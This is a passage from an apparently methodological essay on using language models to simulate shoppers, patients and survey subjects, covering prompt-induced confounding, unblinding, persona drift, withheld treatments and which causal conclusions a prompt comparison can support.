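Researchers who study real shoppers often deal with confounding by controlling for more variables, such as income or past purchases. They do this in the analysis, after the shoppers have decided. In a simulation, the variables have to go into the prompt, where they can influence the decision.

Gui and Toubia first gave the model 500 invented customers per product, each with an age, an income and other characteristics. This improved the demand curve but didn't fully correct it. For Coca-Cola, they then added that a competing brand cost $8.26. The curve turned into a step, with the simulated customers always buying at or below the competitor's price and never above it. Real shoppers have different tastes and often don't check the other price. Psychologists use the term focalism for giving too much weight to whatever a question mentions.

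A stated competing price sometimes has a less extreme effect. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), simulated shoppers almost always chose Pampers when they cost less than Huggies, which were priced at 30 cents, but Pampers' share declined more gradually as their price rose above that.

Gui and Toubia also added personal details to the prompt in 12 stages and compared the simulated purchase probabilities with those of real people who had answered the same pricing questions. With 14 demographic variables, the average error was 0.225. Adding a score for how easily a person spends money cut it to 0.097. The error then rose almost steadily as they added measures such as numeracy and environmental attitudes, reaching 0.203 with 25 variables. They suggest the cause is focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever details are mentioned. But they added the variables in only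 one order, so which variables they added may matter more than how many. Adding just one variable, risk aversion, raised the error from 0.099 to 0.141.

In a caveat test, stating the shop's usual rate of late deliveries in the prompt stops the model from inferring that rate from the caveat. It may also make the model rely on the rate more than it would with a real user's prompt, which might not mention it.

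### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia propose telling the model how the experiment is designed, which they call unblinding. In most studies with people, researchers hide the design so that participants behave naturally. In their unblinded prompt, Gui and Toubia state that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This tells the model that the price carries no information about the shop.

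Unblinding reduced the error in every model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, including reasoning models. The reductions ranged from 1% to more than 60%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the human answers for three of four product groups and tested it on the fourth. In some runs, they mixed in 10,000 irrelevant Amazon purchase records. The table shows the average error in the purchase probability.

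| Training of GPT-4o mini | Blinded test prompt | Unblinded test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blinded prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, unblinded prompts | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blinded prompts | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded prompts | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Always answering 50% gives an error of at most 0.5. In the top row, the original model with a blinded prompt did worse than that, and an error of 0.397 is still large. Unblinding helped most when the training data were mixed. Unblinding only the test prompt cut the error from 0.233 to 0.126 in a model trained without any unblinded prompts.

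The comparison of prompts has a weakness, because the unblinded prompt changes more than the disclosure. It also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, and it adds the range of prices, whose midpoint is the regular price. Either change could improve the forecasts even if the word "randomly" had no effect. A tester could isolate the effect of that word by keeping the expert role and the price range but stating that shops had set the prices themselves.

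Disclosure may also change what the model simulates. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that explicit experimental framing can alter the psychological process under study, even if it restores a plausible demand curve. A model that is told it is in a pricing experiment may reproduce the textbook rule that demand falls with price. The average would improve, but the simulation would show little about how people decide.

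Disclosing the design also isn't always enough. Kong and colleagues restored a downward-sloping demand curve by stating the design, but in games where players have to anticipate one another, the four models they tested also needed guidance on how to reason.

A tester could unblind a caveat in the same way, by adding that the accuracy figure was drawn at random and reveals nothing else about the shop. If the shift gets closer to the warranted one, the model's inferences about the shop probably explain part of the original gap. Real users don't write such sentences, so the version without disclosure better reflects what users will see.

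### The same person twice

A researcher can run a simulation with and without a treatment while keeping the text that describes the subject the same. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the researcher can always observe the same simulated subject in both conditions, which is impossible in an experiment on people. In *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), Lin, Yun and colleagues argue that the person the model simulates can differ between the conditions even when the description doesn't.

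Their example is a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health-coaching programs. If the program discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may continue as though the man were a serious athlete. If the program uses more general terms, the model may continue as though he were less active. A difference in satisfaction could then come from the programs or from the model's different assumptions about the man.

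Write L for the description in the prompt, X for everything else about the person, A for the treatment and Y for the response. In a randomised trial, the average response to treatment a is

Σ P(X | L) × E(Y | A = a, X, L), summed over the possible X.

In a simulation, P(X | A = a, L) replaces P(X | L), so the mixture of people can change with the treatment. The same thing happens in the fairy-tale example, except that here the context is the imagined person.

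Lin and colleagues detect the change with a negative control outcome, a question whose answer the treatment shouldn't affect. After the treatment, they ask the simulated person about race, citizenship or political party, and calculate the total variation distance between the answers in the two conditions. The treatment was a leading statement before a political survey question in one experiment, and a conversation with a program that praised or criticised a book or film in others. All six models, including two versions of one Qwen model, drifted in at least some experiments, by very different amounts.

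Most of the models had 30 replies per condition. With that many replies, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.10 on a yes-or-no question whose true split is even in both conditions. A shift in ideology is also weaker evidence of drift than a shift in race, because a real person who has just read a political statement might describe their own politics differently.

Adding details to the description often reduced the drift. In the survey experiment, however, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased it in several models. Adding religious habits and questions tailored to the experiment reduced it.

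A caveat test can use the same method. If the prompt doesn't state how often shipments arrive late, the tester can ask for that rate in a separate conversation, once with the 90% figure and once with the 60% figure. A difference between the answers would show that the caveat has changed the imagined shop.

### Withheld treatments

A model can still infer information that has been removed from its prompt. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, asked models to predict the difference in outcomes between the treatment and comparison groups of clinical trials. The models saw each of 878 such comparisons twice, once with the full trial plan and once with every mention of the treatment removed. From the redacted plan, a language model could still infer the class of drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, using the disease, the outcome measure and the admission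 criteria.

If a tester creates a reference condition by deleting the tracking report but leaves in an angry email from the customer, the model can still infer some of the report's content from the email.

Koyun's study also contains evidence that a model can account for the effect of a stated treatment. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 what the patients received reduced its squared error by 20% (95% interval 8% to 31%). When Koyun swapped the two groups, the predicted difference changed sign in 86% of the comparisons, and naming an unrelated drug made the predictions worse than naming none. The swap is weaker evidence because most comparisons in the full dataset were with a placebo or no treatment, so a simple rule that drugs beat placebos would produce the same reversal. Some of the published results may also have been in the models' training data. For Llama 3.1 70B, Koyun could check 217 comparisons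 from trials that ended after its training data did, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether this affected the results.

### The case for prompts as interventions

In *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators*, Okita (2026) argues that a prompt can be a legitimate way to intervene on a concept. Okita looks for mathematical concepts that a model knows but fails to use. Observing which concepts appear in correct solutions would mislead, because a hard problem makes the model less likely both to use a concept and to succeed. Okita therefore adds the sentence "Assume mastery of [concept]" to the prompt and measures the change in the success rate.

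The argument rests on an analogy with drug trials. Giving a patient a drug is an intervention whatever the drug does inside the body, as long as patients' conditions don't affect who receives it. Likewise, the procedure selects the concept without regard to how hard the problem is, so difficulty can't confound the comparison. Okita doesn't claim that the sentence sets the model's internal state exactly.

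This is right about what random assignment requires, and it identifies the effect of adding the sentence. To call that the effect of mastering the concept, we need a further assumption, which Okita states as a bound. The error of the estimate is at most a constant δ plus a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√M for M replies. Here δ is the largest allowed total variation distance between the model's answers under the prompt and its answers under an ideal intervention on the concept.

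Okita expects δ to be small if three conditions hold:

- The model represents the concept locally, so the sentence activates little else.
- The concepts don't strongly influence one another.
- The model already has the knowledge, so the sentence activates it and doesn't supply it.

Nobody has measured δ, and Okita leaves a test of the second condition to future work.

The evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 67 problems that it solved between 10% and 50% of the time. The best concept for each problem raised the success rate by 0.219 on average, and a concept from an unrelated field raised it by 0.039. But this compares the best of 3 to 15 candidates with a single control, and each estimate uses only 10 replies. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and no concept has an effect, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, and the best of eight concepts would still appear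 to raise the rate by about 0.2. Testing the best concept again with new replies would remove this bias.

The third condition is also doubtful here, because the procedure took some of the concepts from solution texts. Naming such a concept can tell the model how to solve the problem, which makes the sentence a hint. Okita proposes two useful checks, trying other wordings and declaring all the candidate concepts mastered at once. If the sentence works only as a generic hint, declaring them all should help as much as declaring the selected concept.

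The defence applies only partly to caveats. Because the tester chooses the 60% figure independently of the question, the test identifies the effect of the sentence. This counts as the effect of the service's reliability only if the sentence changes how the model uses the report and little else, and does not act as a clue about the shop.

### What a prompt comparison can support

The table assumes that the tester has compared the same questions with and without a caveat, or with two versions of it.

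| Conclusion | Status | Reason or added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Adding this sentence changed this model's answers to these questions. | Licensed | The tester chose the prompts, kept the model and settings the same, and drew enough replies to rule out chance. |
| The sentence had no effect larger than a given size on these answers. | Licensed | The confidence interval excludes larger effects. |
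| The stated reliability caused the change. | Only with added assumptions | Other wordings of the same fact have similar effects, and the change exceeds the paraphrase baseline. |
| The model discounted the report. | Only with added assumptions | The caveat doesn't move the answer when the report is absent, and the model's other assumptions about the shop stay the same. |
| The model treats the shipment as less likely to be late in general. | Only with added assumptions | The change carries over to questions that don't mention the caveat. |
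| Real customers would respond to a price or message as the simulated ones did. | Only with added assumptions | The imagined people and shops don't change with the treatment, and the simulation matches human data from similar experiments. |
| The same simulated person would respond differently to the two treatments. | Not licensed | Identical descriptions don't guarantee identical imagined people. |
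| A less reliable tracking service makes shipments late more often. | Not licensed | The edit changed a description, and the model may have used it as a clue. |
| The model's later answer confirms its earlier one. | Not licensed | The earlier answer was in the text that the model continued. |
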